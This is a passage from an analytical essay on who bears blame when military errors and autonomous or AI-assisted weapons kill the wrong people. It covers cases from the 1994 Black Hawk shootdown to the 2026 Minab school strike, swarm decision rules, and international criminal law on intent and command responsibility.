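An Air Force task force of more than 120 people concluded that two individual failures had contributed to the shootdown. The AWACS crew hadn't given the pilots an accurate picture, and the pilots had misidentified the target. Leveson and colleagues accept both findings but also examine each level above the crew and pilots, which changes how some of the apparent culprits look.

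For example, the Black Hawk pilots used the wrong radio frequency, which seems to have been their fault. But the task force commander testified that his staff had described this to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters' radios couldn't work with the fighters' anti-jamming mode. It would have been one if the F-15 pilots had been ordered to turn that mode off for Black Hawks, but their orders listed only other aircraft without the new radios. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had also complained that fighters kept locking radar onto them and that they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighter pilots.

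The pilots' misidentification also had earlier causes. The Army had supplied the Air Force with photographs of Black Hawks taken from the ground, while fighter pilots see helicopters from above. None showed the extra fuel tanks that made the Black Hawks on this mission look like armed Hinds. The pilots' training had the same kind of gap as the loitering weapon's, from which the Designer left out snow.

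The commander, Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, wrongly assumed that every squadron received the helicopters' flight schedules. He flew F-16s and saw the schedules in the orders at F-16 briefings, where they appeared because the head of the F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to obtain them. Pilkington also rode in the helicopters and had the impression that the AWACS was tracking them well. He was paying attention, but his feedback came from the parts of the operation that worked. After a reorganization in 1991, nobody held the post responsible for communication between the Army and Air Force headquarters, and the two chains of command met only at his level.

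The president of the original investigation had already described a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force. The control analysis adds an explanation of why people at each level thought the next level was working. Similar studies followed, and researchers began using the case to test the methods themselves. Blane, Rafferty and Stanton (2012), in *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems*, used it to examine how well such methods cope with several interacting systems.

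### Designing a team with machines in it

In 1994 the pilots fired before their supervisors could react. An autonomous weapon can leave supervisors even less time to react, or remove their link to it, so more of the control has to come earlier.

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), four researchers at the Dutch research institute TNO, write in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that modern war has no single moral decision maker. They cite an analysis that found 24 stages between the decision to go to war and an attack. People can exercise prior control, before a moral problem arises, or real-time control, while it is happening. Prior control leaves more time to think but less information about the situation. Real-time control allows decisions based on more information, provided that the person receives it and has time to use it. The researchers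 recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for adjustments.

Under their rule, humans make all the moral decisions and machines only carry them out. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that someone made before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognizes the sound of a certain kind of ship is harder to classify. They admit that there is no sharp boundary and that experts have to judge how much freedom a machine has to interpret its orders. The loitering weapon is at least as hard to classify as the mine, because it searches for its target. The rule therefore doesn't settle whether the force could use the weapon, but it points to the right question, which is how much the Commander left to the software.

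*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, as well as the drone that explodes. In a STAMP diagram, such software would have its own box as a controller, with a model of the world that somebody has to check.

### Cooked apples

Devitt builds on Crawford's complaint that militaries blame a few bad soldiers. She adds "cooked" apples to the categories of bad apples, who kill deliberately, and mad apples, who can no longer cope with decisions in war. Cooked apples are good soldiers whose own organization puts them in situations where they can't make good decisions. She thinks artificial intelligence will produce more of them, because it takes over the perceiving, remembering and reasoning that people need to do themselves to be responsible.

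She accepts the usual conditions for blame, such as knowledge and freedom. An operator who has seconds to accept or reject a computer's assessment may not meet them. She mentions a medical program that learned to predict serious covid from scans, partly based on whether patients were lying down. A doctor with time could discover such a mistake, but a soldier under fire probably couldn't. The Cipher Brief describes a similar problem in Ukraine, where a human may stay in the loop in name, but there are more targets than any operator can review.

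Devitt expects the public to punish operators anyway, because they are nearest to the deaths. Researchers call an operator in this position a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. To detect this danger early, she proposes adding questions about responsibility to the interviews researchers use to reconstruct how people make decisions. She also proposes that armed forces assess the mental strain of working with AI as they would any other risk at work.

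Circumstances only partly determined what the F-15 pilots did. Their training was poor, and almost everyone had told them there were no friendly helicopters in the zone. But nothing forced them to hurry. The mission director said they had time to fly back to Turkey, refuel and return before the helicopters could leave the zone. Pilkington thought they wanted to fire before two F-16s arrived, because F-16 pilots had scored all the recent victories. The Operator in the farmers' case had no such choice, because nothing was wrong while an abort was still possible.

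### Who decides in a swarm?

With a group of drones, the point of decision also depends on the rule for combining what they detect. Burak Oktenli's *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, each drone must meet its own targeting threshold before the group attacks. In the second, the operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets. In the third, one drone leads and the others follow.

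Suppose five drones find the farmers' convoy, and each drone's software estimates the probability that it consists of launchers. The estimates are 95%, 90%, 85%, 60% and 40%, and the threshold for attack is 80%.

| Rule | Result | Human decision to examine |
|---|---|---|
| All five must reach the threshold | No attack | Who set the threshold |
| Any three must reach it | Attack | Who decided that three were enough |
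| The leader decides | Attack if the leader is one of the first three | Who chose and programmed the leader |

The drones detect the same things in each row, so whether the farmers live depends on a rule that someone chose long before the flight, perhaps an engineer who thought of it as a technical detail. Oktenli concludes that lawyers should examine this rule when they review a new weapon, because a commander can't later point to a human decision that the design never required. He also wants tamper-proof records of how the drones reached a result, but warns that such records can be consistent and still wrong if an enemy has slowly fed the sensors false data. Requiring all five drones to agree may not help either, because drones with the same software may all make the same mistake.

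Oktenli finds all three patterns in the war in Ukraine, but other specialists use the word "swarm" more strictly. Writers at War on the Rocks say they have seen no evidence of true swarming anywhere, and they don't count drones that follow a leader as a swarm. The half-dozen drones over Zaporizhzhia weren't transmitting, so they probably couldn't have combined their readings by any rule.

### A map without culprits

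The main objection to this approach is that a map of control loops shows what failed but not who deserves blame. Its makers agree, and Leveson wrote that the best accident models "will go beyond assigning blame". In a thesis she supervised, McCarthy applied STAMP to another friendly-fire incident with the same aim. There are good practical reasons for this, since people who fear punishment hide what they know. Wickson and May changed their accounts within about a week, once they faced an investigation that could lead to trial.

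But a method that finds a reason for every mistake can also make every mistake look excusable, and one official counted more than 130 mistakes in the shootdown. The accident board's investigation illustrates this danger. Its legal adviser said the board concentrated on failures of command and control partly because the whole operation had become so lax. The board's report left out the pilots' duty to contact the officer who could have stopped them. GAO thought that including this could have raised further questions about the pilots and influenced the disciplinary decisions.

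Defenders can reply that the map, unlike a list of the people at the scene, shows who could have changed the structure. Within 24 hours of the shootdown, commanders had revised the rules of engagement, added helicopter flight times to the daily orders and clarified the AWACS crew's duties. They evidently could have made these changes the day before. Whether they are to blame also depends on what each of them knew and how difficult the change would have been. This differs even among generals. Pilkington had noticed that nobody on his staff flew F-15s and had asked the commander of the 17th Air Force several times for such a pilot, but one was found only after the accident.

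Pilkington was among the seven officers under investigation in Europe in the disciplinary proceedings. The commander of the 17th Air Force, the office that had refused Pilkington's request, could send them to trial.

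## How have armed forces assigned blame when many errors killed the wrong people?

The Black Hawk shootdown led to one trial and no conviction. Six other cases help show whether that was typical. In each, several people made mistakes, and in most, some part of the armed force had information that could have saved the victims. Only the Patriot batteries of 2003 came close to being autonomous weapons.

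### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired, and they killed all 290 people on board the Airbus, including 66 children.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation. Tapes from Aegis, the ship's computerized combat system, showed the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members had told Rogers that it was descending and that it had sent a military code. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led them to misread correct data. One operator had probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, which served both civilian and military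 flights. The ship's large displays didn't show altitude, so the crew had to work out from smaller screens whether the aircraft was climbing.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that the crew had made errors but didn't think these made anyone culpable. He also blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly over a gun battle. The head of Central Command had favoured a letter of censure for the ship's air-defence officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci decided against any discipline. Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. The Navy worked on its displays and paid for a long research programme on decisions under stress. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice. It agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims and expressed deep regret, but admitted no legal liability.

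### The Patriot batteries

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base and killed both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot.

A British board of inquiry found that the battery's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. Its criteria for such missiles were too broad for Iraq, where none threatened the battery. The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew couldn't easily check with headquarters. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and with less than a minute to decide, they fired.

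In the second case, nobody gave a specific order to fire at the Hornet. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes about military technology, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the Patriot system displayed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. Officers ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without realizing that the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired. The Patriot met the definition of an autonomous weapon for those few seconds.

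In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot system's performance. It criticized the identification equipment, the poor links between batteries and an operating philosophy that gave operators too little control. It also pointed out that Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one flight in 10,000, it would still produce about four false alarms, and nearly a third of all alarms would concern friendly aircraft. An operator who trusted the system because it is almost always right would therefore be making a serious mistake.

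The Army changed the software and improved the radio links. No one is publicly known to have been disciplined for either shootdown. The families of the dead servicemen were entitled to ordinary military benefits, and no separate payment is publicly known.

### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. It killed 42 people, all of them patients, their relatives or staff of the aid organization Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The intended target was a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized.

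Central Command published a redacted version of its investigation in April 2016. The gunship had taken off early to help troops in danger, without a full briefing and without the list of protected sites loaded. One of its data links then failed. After the crew moved away to avoid a possible missile, the coordinates they had received led their sensors to an empty field. They then looked for a building that matched a verbal description and found the hospital. The officer on the ground who authorized the attack could see neither the hospital nor the intended target.

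A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had a list of protected sites that included the hospital, because MSF had supplied its location, but nobody checked the coordinates against the list. MSF telephoned during the attack, and the military took about 17 more minutes to stop.

Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative penalties. One officer lost his command, and the others got reprimands, counselling or retraining. Nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who headed Central Command, said that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that this was not a war crime because they hadn't meant to hit a hospital. The military retrained more than 9,000 people and began loading lists of protected sites into aircraft in advance. It paid $6,000 for each person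 killed and $3,000 for each person injured, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. MSF asked for an independent international investigation, but none took place.

### The white Toyota in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The target was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organization and drove a white Toyota Corolla. Three days earlier a bomber had killed 13 American troops at the airport, and American forces had intelligence reports that another attacker would use the same model and color of car. Drone operators followed Ahmadi for about eight hours and interpreted ordinary errands, such as loading water containers, as preparations for a bombing.

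The Pentagon defended the strike until reporters discredited its account. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought people watching in real time could easily have missed the child. He recommended that future strike teams include someone whose job is to question what the others believe.

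General Said left discipline to the chain of command. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked the generals leading Central Command and Special Operations Command for recommendations, and neither recommended punishing anyone. The Pentagon offered the family money and help leaving the country, but a year later many relatives were still waiting to be resettled. The strike also prompted the Pentagon to build up its staff working on civilian harm, which Hegseth later cut.

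### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On the night of 1 April 2024 an Israeli drone fired at three cars in Gaza, one after another, and killed seven people working for the charity World Central Kitchen. The charity had agreed its route with the Israeli military. Within days an Israeli inquiry led by Yoav Har-Even, a retired general, found that the plan hadn't reached the people directing the drone. They had seen a gunman on an aid truck earlier and concluded that Hamas had taken over the cars. They also thought they saw a weapon in one car, but it was probably a bag. The drone's camera couldn't show the charity's logos on the car roofs in the dark.

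Israel's military said that the strikes broke its standing procedures. It dismissed a major and a reserve colonel, and reprimanded the brigade commander, the division commander and the head of Southern Command. Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, examined the case for his government because one of the dead was Australian. He reported in August 2024 that the strikes resulted from serious failures but that nobody had knowingly targeted the charity. By then, Israel had improved its coordination with aid groups and introduced vehicle markings visible to thermal cameras. Binskin recommended an apology to the families and compensation. No payment or criminal charge is publicly known.

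### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the most detailed account of the causes, gives a slightly different count of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

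That account comes from anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. They said some staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American targeting database still classified it as part of the compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the two by 2017, and that by 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, reviewers looked at the building again in later years but didn't correct the entry.

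It is less clear which images the planners used. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that they relied on imagery about seven years old that didn't show the school. Judging by commercial imagery, though, images from 2019 should have shown it, so either the planners' images were older or nobody recognized the school in them.

The officials also blamed the pace of the campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. The civilian-harm staff did not review the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because officers had decided not to involve them in planning. No one knows whether a review would have caught the mistake.

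Staff probably used artificial intelligence to prepare the strike. They entered the site into Maven, the Palantir software that combines data for targeting, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Work that used to take hours took minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to warn them about old or contradictory intelligence, although the officials couldn't explain why. Palantir told reporters that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Hehir (2026) notes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that American officials have confirmed using AI to assist with air strikes in Iran. But no published official finding confirms that they used it for this strike, and there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. "Recommended" could mean that software ranked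 the site highly or that officers did. Either way, people approved this specific building before the launch, so the Tomahawks weren't autonomous weapons.

In September a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It said the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence. The mission wrote that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The State Department said it gave the report no credibility.

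It is hard to say who was aware of the risk. The analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed, but no public evidence shows that anyone who approved the target had read the analyst's note. The charge of recklessness is stronger when applied to the whole campaign. Commanders who hurriedly approve a thousand targets from a database they know nobody has fully checked can expect some entries to be wrong.

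No punishment has been announced. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they wanted to hold the report back until after the November elections. It was still secret at the end of November. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. The United States still hasn't accepted responsibility, although the head of Central Command told Congress in May that the impact corresponded to an American strike. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. The families have received nothing from the US government, and in November an Iranian court held the first hearing in their suit for compensation.

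### Comparing the outcomes

| Case and deaths | Main causes found | Punishment | Changes | What victims received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 290 | Crew misread correct data under stress, with poor displays | None | Work on displays, research on stress | $61.8 million for Iranian families, no admission of liability |
| Patriots, 3 | Software misclassified aircraft, weak links and training | None publicly known | New software and radio links | No separate payment publicly known |
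| Kunduz, 42 | Hurried take-off, failed equipment, unchecked coordinates | 16 people, administrative only | Retraining, preloaded lists of protected sites | $6,000 per death, $3,000 per injury, money for rebuilding |
| Kabul, 10 | Confirmation bias, poor communication | None | New civilian-harm programme | Offers of money and resettlement |
| World Central Kitchen, 7 | Route plan not passed on, mistaken identification | Two officers dismissed, three reprimanded | Better coordination and markings | No payment publicly known |
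| Minab, over 150 | Old target data, haste, too much trust in Maven (unpublished inquiry) | None announced | New checks in Maven | Nothing from the United States |

After Kunduz the penalties reached a general, and after the strike on the convoy they reached the head of Southern Command. The Patriot and drone crews went unpunished as far as anyone knows. These cases don't support the common claim that blame falls on the lowest ranks, or the idea of a moral crumple zone, which predicts that it falls on whoever is closest to the machine. However, the Israeli penalties were lighter for higher ranks, since the major and the colonel lost their posts while their superiors kept theirs. Names and most ranks are blacked out in the Kunduz report, so outsiders can't check whether the same happened there. In none of the six cases is anyone known to have been punished for designing a display, setting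 a classification rule or maintaining a database.

Three of the five completed investigations found many causes and ended without punishment. But finding many causes does not always prevent punishment. Kunduz had at least as many causes as Kabul and led to sixteen penalties. No one is known to have stood trial in any of the six cases.

Who was punished may have depended on whether somebody had broken an existing rule. After Kunduz and the convoy strike, investigators found breaches of the rules of engagement or of standing procedures. Said found no violation in Kabul, Rogers had the authority to defend his ship, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had largely done what their training taught them. The number of dead doesn't explain who was punished, since the Vincennes killed far more people than the other five incidents put together.

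If this is right, the force in the farmers' case would probably punish nobody. No rule required the Commander to ask about snow or the Analyst to report tractors, and the Procurer may have had the authority to waive the retest. A force with few written duties would then find few people to punish, which gives it a reason to leave duties unwritten. Outside pressure may also explain the punishments, since the victims in Kunduz and Gaza worked for well-known international organizations and had the backing of foreign governments or the press. Two cases that led to punishment can't show whether the broken rules or the pressure mattered more.

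Armed forces sometimes admit fault openly, contrary to the third claim, that they accept it only through payments and reforms. General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed Central Command in 2021, publicly called the Kabul strike a mistake and said he was fully responsible for it. Israel admitted a grave mistake and dismissed officers, with no known payment. The United States came closer to that claim after Vincennes, when it paid without admitting liability. Minab has so far led to a software reform but no payment or admission. Each of these responses can evidently occur without the others.

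Accepting responsibility needn't lead to anything further. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), former Ranger officer Ray Ramos recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, so he authorized fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, but answering for a decision in this way is different from being at fault for it.

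### Beyond the famous cases

All six cases became famous, and five involve the United States. Armed forces that publish nothing, such as Russia's, don't appear. Fame probably distorts the results too, because an armed force under public pressure investigates more thoroughly and has more reason to punish someone. Some penalties also stay private.

Larger studies suggest that armed forces usually investigate less and punish less. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute examined 228 American military investigations from 2002 to 2015 in *In Search of Answers* (2020). Investigators had visited the site in only 16% of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in about a fifth. Azmat Khan of The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths in the air war against Islamic State. She reported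 in *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021) that none recorded a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action, and that fewer than a dozen victims or families had received condolence payments.

The British research group Action on Armed Violence counted 52 cases between October 2023 and June 2025 that the Israeli military said it had investigated or would investigate. One had led to a prison sentence, and 46 had either ended without a finding of fault or remained unresolved. The dismissals after the convoy strike were therefore unusual.

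These studies cannot show that dividing the work itself protects people from blame, because none compares similar mistakes that differed only in how many people contributed. Many of the assessments Khan read were short checks of whether a report of deaths was credible and were not designed to decide on discipline. The Israeli count relied on cases in the English-language press, and some of the open cases were recent.

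### When nobody is at fault

A decision to punish nobody can be correct, because people sometimes do everything reasonably expected of them and still kill the wrong person. Punishing one of them to satisfy the public would be unjust. The decision is credible if the investigators asked what each person could have known and done, including those who wrote the procedures and set the pace of operations, and if someone outside the chain of command can check the investigators' reasons.

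The Kabul finding only partly passes this test. The drone team worked under a real threat, and Said explained their mistake well. But an honest mistake can still be negligent, and nobody looked for an innocent explanation in eight hours, which is a long time. The generals who then recommended no punishment commanded the organizations that had carried out the strike.

Fogarty's published report concentrated on what happened aboard the Vincennes. Crowe did not publicly confirm until 1992 that the ship had been inside Iranian territorial waters when it fired. Why Rogers had taken his ship there and whether his superiors should have stopped him matter at least as much in assigning fault as what a sailor read on a screen.

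Armed forces can fail to examine senior commanders' decisions even when the dead are their own soldiers. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in a Kuwaiti port. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes the Army's review, which found that radar hadn't detected the drone. The public parts of the review recommend no discipline. That may be fair if the only issue is what happened in the last twenty minutes before the strike. But survivors said that commanders had ignored warnings about the building, which had wooden sides. One survivor, a major, filed a complaint with Congress and named two generals in an interview, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. His allegations may be wrong, but more than fifty pages of the review are blank,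 so readers can't tell how well the investigators examined the decision to put soldiers there.

Examining decisions higher up the chain of command doesn't always identify someone to blame, though. The Defense Science Board examined the Patriot's design and operating philosophy, but many engineers and officers had shaped these over decades, so it could recommend changes but had no one to name. The choices in the officials' account of Minab are more recent and easier to identify, such as the cuts to the civilian-harm staff and the demand for a thousand targets in a day. Hegseth made or allowed those cuts, and he also heads the department that decides when the public will read the report.

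### What an autonomous weapon would record

The Aegis tapes were the best evidence in the Vincennes case because they contradicted what the crew sincerely remembered. An autonomous weapon could provide more evidence of this kind. If it stored its camera images, the scores its software gave each object and the exact software version, investigators could run the same images through the same software again, which they could not do with the decisions of an officer aboard the Vincennes. They could also change one thing at a time, for example by raising the threshold for an attack or using the version before the last update, and see whether the farmers would have lived.

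The replay would work only if the force had kept everything that affected the result. If it saved the images but not the software version, a later version might recognize the tractors, and the manufacturer could say that its product works. A weapon that learns in use would have to save its state before every attack. Because the weapon destroys itself when it hits, it would have to transmit its data before impact, which is difficult under jamming and reveals its position. In Zaporizhzhia, experts could read the code only because some drones of the same type had failed to explode.

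Investigators would lose other evidence. In the Black Hawk and Kunduz cases, they could ask crew members what they had seen and why they fired, and compare the answers with the radio recordings. They couldn't question an autonomous weapon this way. A log might show that the software rated the convoy as launchers with 87% confidence, but investigators couldn't tell from that number why it did so, or that the Tester had seen the same mistake before.

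To assign blame for the farmers' deaths, investigators would therefore need records from offices as well as from the weapon. These would include the test report and a list of who opened it, the Procurer's waiver and the reasons for it, the limits the Commander set, and any warnings on the Commander's screen. In Minab, the most revealing evidence was an analyst's note from seven years earlier, which no missile or targeting program would have recorded.

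Armed forces don't reliably keep or share such records now. Hehir, who campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, writes that when people asked whether AI had contributed to American strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it couldn't tell. If she is right, the records were inadequate even for a war in which humans chose the targets. Outsiders will also have less to compare a log with, because the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports in August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Without those reports, a family's lawyer who learned which version of the software had killed someone would find it much harder to discover whether that version had already failed in testing.

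## Can a collective be guilty when international crimes are tried against individuals?

Even if the farmers' families had every record, they would still need a person to accuse, because international criminal courts try people, not armies. The usual justification goes back to the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, which tried leading Nazis after the Second World War. Its judges wrote in 1946 that crimes against international law are committed "by men, not by abstract entities", and that the law could be enforced only by punishing those men.

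The judges were answering defence lawyers who claimed that international law bound only states, so nobody was personally liable for what the German state had done. Another tribunal at Nuremberg, whose judgment appears in the Mazal Library, called this claim "a fallacy of no small proportion". Armies had long punished soldiers for breaking the laws of war, but Steiner and Alston write in a human rights casebook that individual responsibility became prominent and clearly defined only after Nuremberg.

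The sentence therefore means that officials can't escape responsibility by saying they acted for the state. It doesn't rule out wrongdoing by groups, and the same judges also declared three organizations criminal.

### Criminal organizations

Under the *London Agreement of 8 August 1945*, the Allies could try people as individuals, as members of organizations, or as both. Article 9 of the tribunal's Charter let the judges declare an organization criminal while trying one of its members, in connection with an act for which they convicted that member. Article 10 then let national courts try other members for belonging to the organization, without reconsidering whether it was criminal. The Americans who designed this procedure wanted to avoid proving the same facts again in thousands of trials.

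Prosecutors accused six groups.

| Group | Criminal? | Limits or reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership Corps of the Nazi Party | Yes | Excluded minor officials such as block leaders |
| Gestapo and SD, the secret police and security service | Yes | Excluded the Gestapo's typists, cleaners and similar staff |
| SS | Yes | Excluded conscripts who had no choice and committed no crimes |
| SA, the party's brownshirts | No | Unimportant after 1934, and members generally took no part in the crimes |
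| Reich Cabinet | No | Had stopped acting as a group, and was small enough for individual trials |
| General Staff and High Command | No | Not a group in the Charter's sense |

The judges called the procedure novel and feared it could cause great injustice. They compared a criminal organization to a conspiracy, whose members cooperate for a criminal purpose. They exempted members who hadn't known about the crimes and those whom the state had drafted, unless they had personally taken part in crimes. They also exempted anyone who had left before the war began. The declarations served mainly to convict individuals, since they imposed no penalty on the organizations, which the Allies had already abolished.

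The last group in the table matters most for autonomous weapons. The prosecutors had accused about 130 officers who held certain top posts at some time between February 1938 and May 1945. The judges found that these officers planned and consulted much as commanders did in other countries, and reasoned that if this made them an organization, the top commanders of every nation were one too. The judges considered the officers "an aggregation of military men" who happened to hold high posts and hadn't known they were joining any group. They still called the officers a disgrace to their profession and recommended individual trials. The Soviet judge dissented.

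This ruling doesn't refute the idea that an armed force can be a group agent, because the prosecutors had accused a list of post-holders, many of whom never served together, rather than the armed forces themselves. But it would be even harder to declare an ordinary air force criminal over a fault in one of its weapons that most of its members had never heard of. No international court could do so today. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), gives the court power only over natural persons.

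### Intent and knowledge

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally attack civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that the mental element comes from Article 30, under which people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have interpreted the second option as requiring virtual certainty. Customary law, which binds states through their general practice, sometimes also covers recklessness. Neither the Statute nor customary law normally covers a soldier's negligence.

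Heller (2023) gives the example of a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he honestly mistakes it for an enemy tank. Heller argues that no court can convict the soldier of a war crime, even if his mistake was grossly negligent.

The Commander in the farmers' case is in much the same position. But suppose the Commander had known about the snow, the tractors and the fault, and that the weapon attacks 19 of every 20 tractors it finds in snow. The deaths would then be close to certain, and a conviction at the ICC would be possible, although in an early decision its judges required direct intent to attack civilians. If the weapon attacked only one in five, launching it would be reckless, which might be enough for a conviction under customary law but probably not at the ICC.

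### Four routes to a conviction

Prosecutors have several ways to connect a person to a crime that other people helped to commit, but none of them applies to the farmers' deaths.

| Route | What a prosecutor must prove | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Co-perpetration | Several people share a plan that will, with virtual certainty, lead to a crime, and the accused makes an essential contribution with intent and knowledge | Nobody knew that the plan would kill farmers |
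| Joint criminal enterprise | The accused contributes to a common plan that is criminal or involves a crime | The plan was to destroy launchers |
| Aiding | Someone commits a crime, and the accused helps for the purpose of making it easier (in customary law, knowing that it does so is enough) | There was no crime to assist, and no such purpose or knowledge |
| Command responsibility | People under the accused's control commit a crime, and the accused knew or should have known and failed to prevent or punish it | No subordinate committed a crime |

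Co-perpetration doesn't always require a criminal aim. In 2012 the ICC convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting and using child soldiers. His plan was to build an army, but the judges found that carrying it out would lead to the recruitment of children. This could worry people who plan long campaigns with autonomous weapons. In the earlier example, where one attack in two hundred hits civilians by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in a thousand attacks is more than 99%, which looks like virtual certainty. However, the planners wouldn't have directed any attack against civilians, and the expected harm might not be excessive. Similarly, the law doesn't treat artillery commanders as war criminals just because they know some shells will go astray.

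Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise in the 1990s. Its extended form can make participants in a criminal plan guilty of a further crime that they foresaw as a possible result. Like the getaway driver's conviction, their guilt depends on having joined something criminal.

A charge of aiding looks more promising when one person knows about a fault. Heller imagines a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The programmer knew about the fault, but the officer who activated the weapon did not. Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. It isn't clear whom the programmer aided, though, because the officer committed no crime. A prosecutor could perhaps argue that the programmer committed the crime through an innocent officer, which the Rome Statute allows,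 but would then probably have to prove that the programmer controlled what the officer did. The Tester is even further from guilt, because the Tester wrote the fault down instead of hiding it and knew nothing about this mission.

### Command responsibility

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces modern command responsibility to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese troops in the Philippines. An American military commission sentenced him to death for failing to control soldiers who committed atrocities. Crootof describes this approach as close to strict liability, or liability without fault, and notes that later tribunals rejected it.

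Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control only if the crimes happened because the commander failed to control those forces properly. The commander must also be shown to have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have them investigated, and a prosecutor must prove that the commander knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known. For civilian superiors, a prosecutor must show that they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

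The "should have known" standard in Article 28 is a negligence standard, but it covers only negligence about subordinates' crimes. It doesn't cover the Commander's failure to ask about snow, because a weapon can't commit a crime and the Operator, who launched it in good faith, didn't commit one. For the same reason, the Commander's superiors aren't liable under Article 28 either.

Having many subordinates need not prevent a commander from being held responsible for their crimes. Heller points out that in the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that prosecutors need not name the guilty subordinates, only show that they belonged to a group under the commander's control. He concludes that autonomous weapons add a new gap in command responsibility only if somebody is guilty, nobody can identify that person, and the person's group is outside any chain of command.

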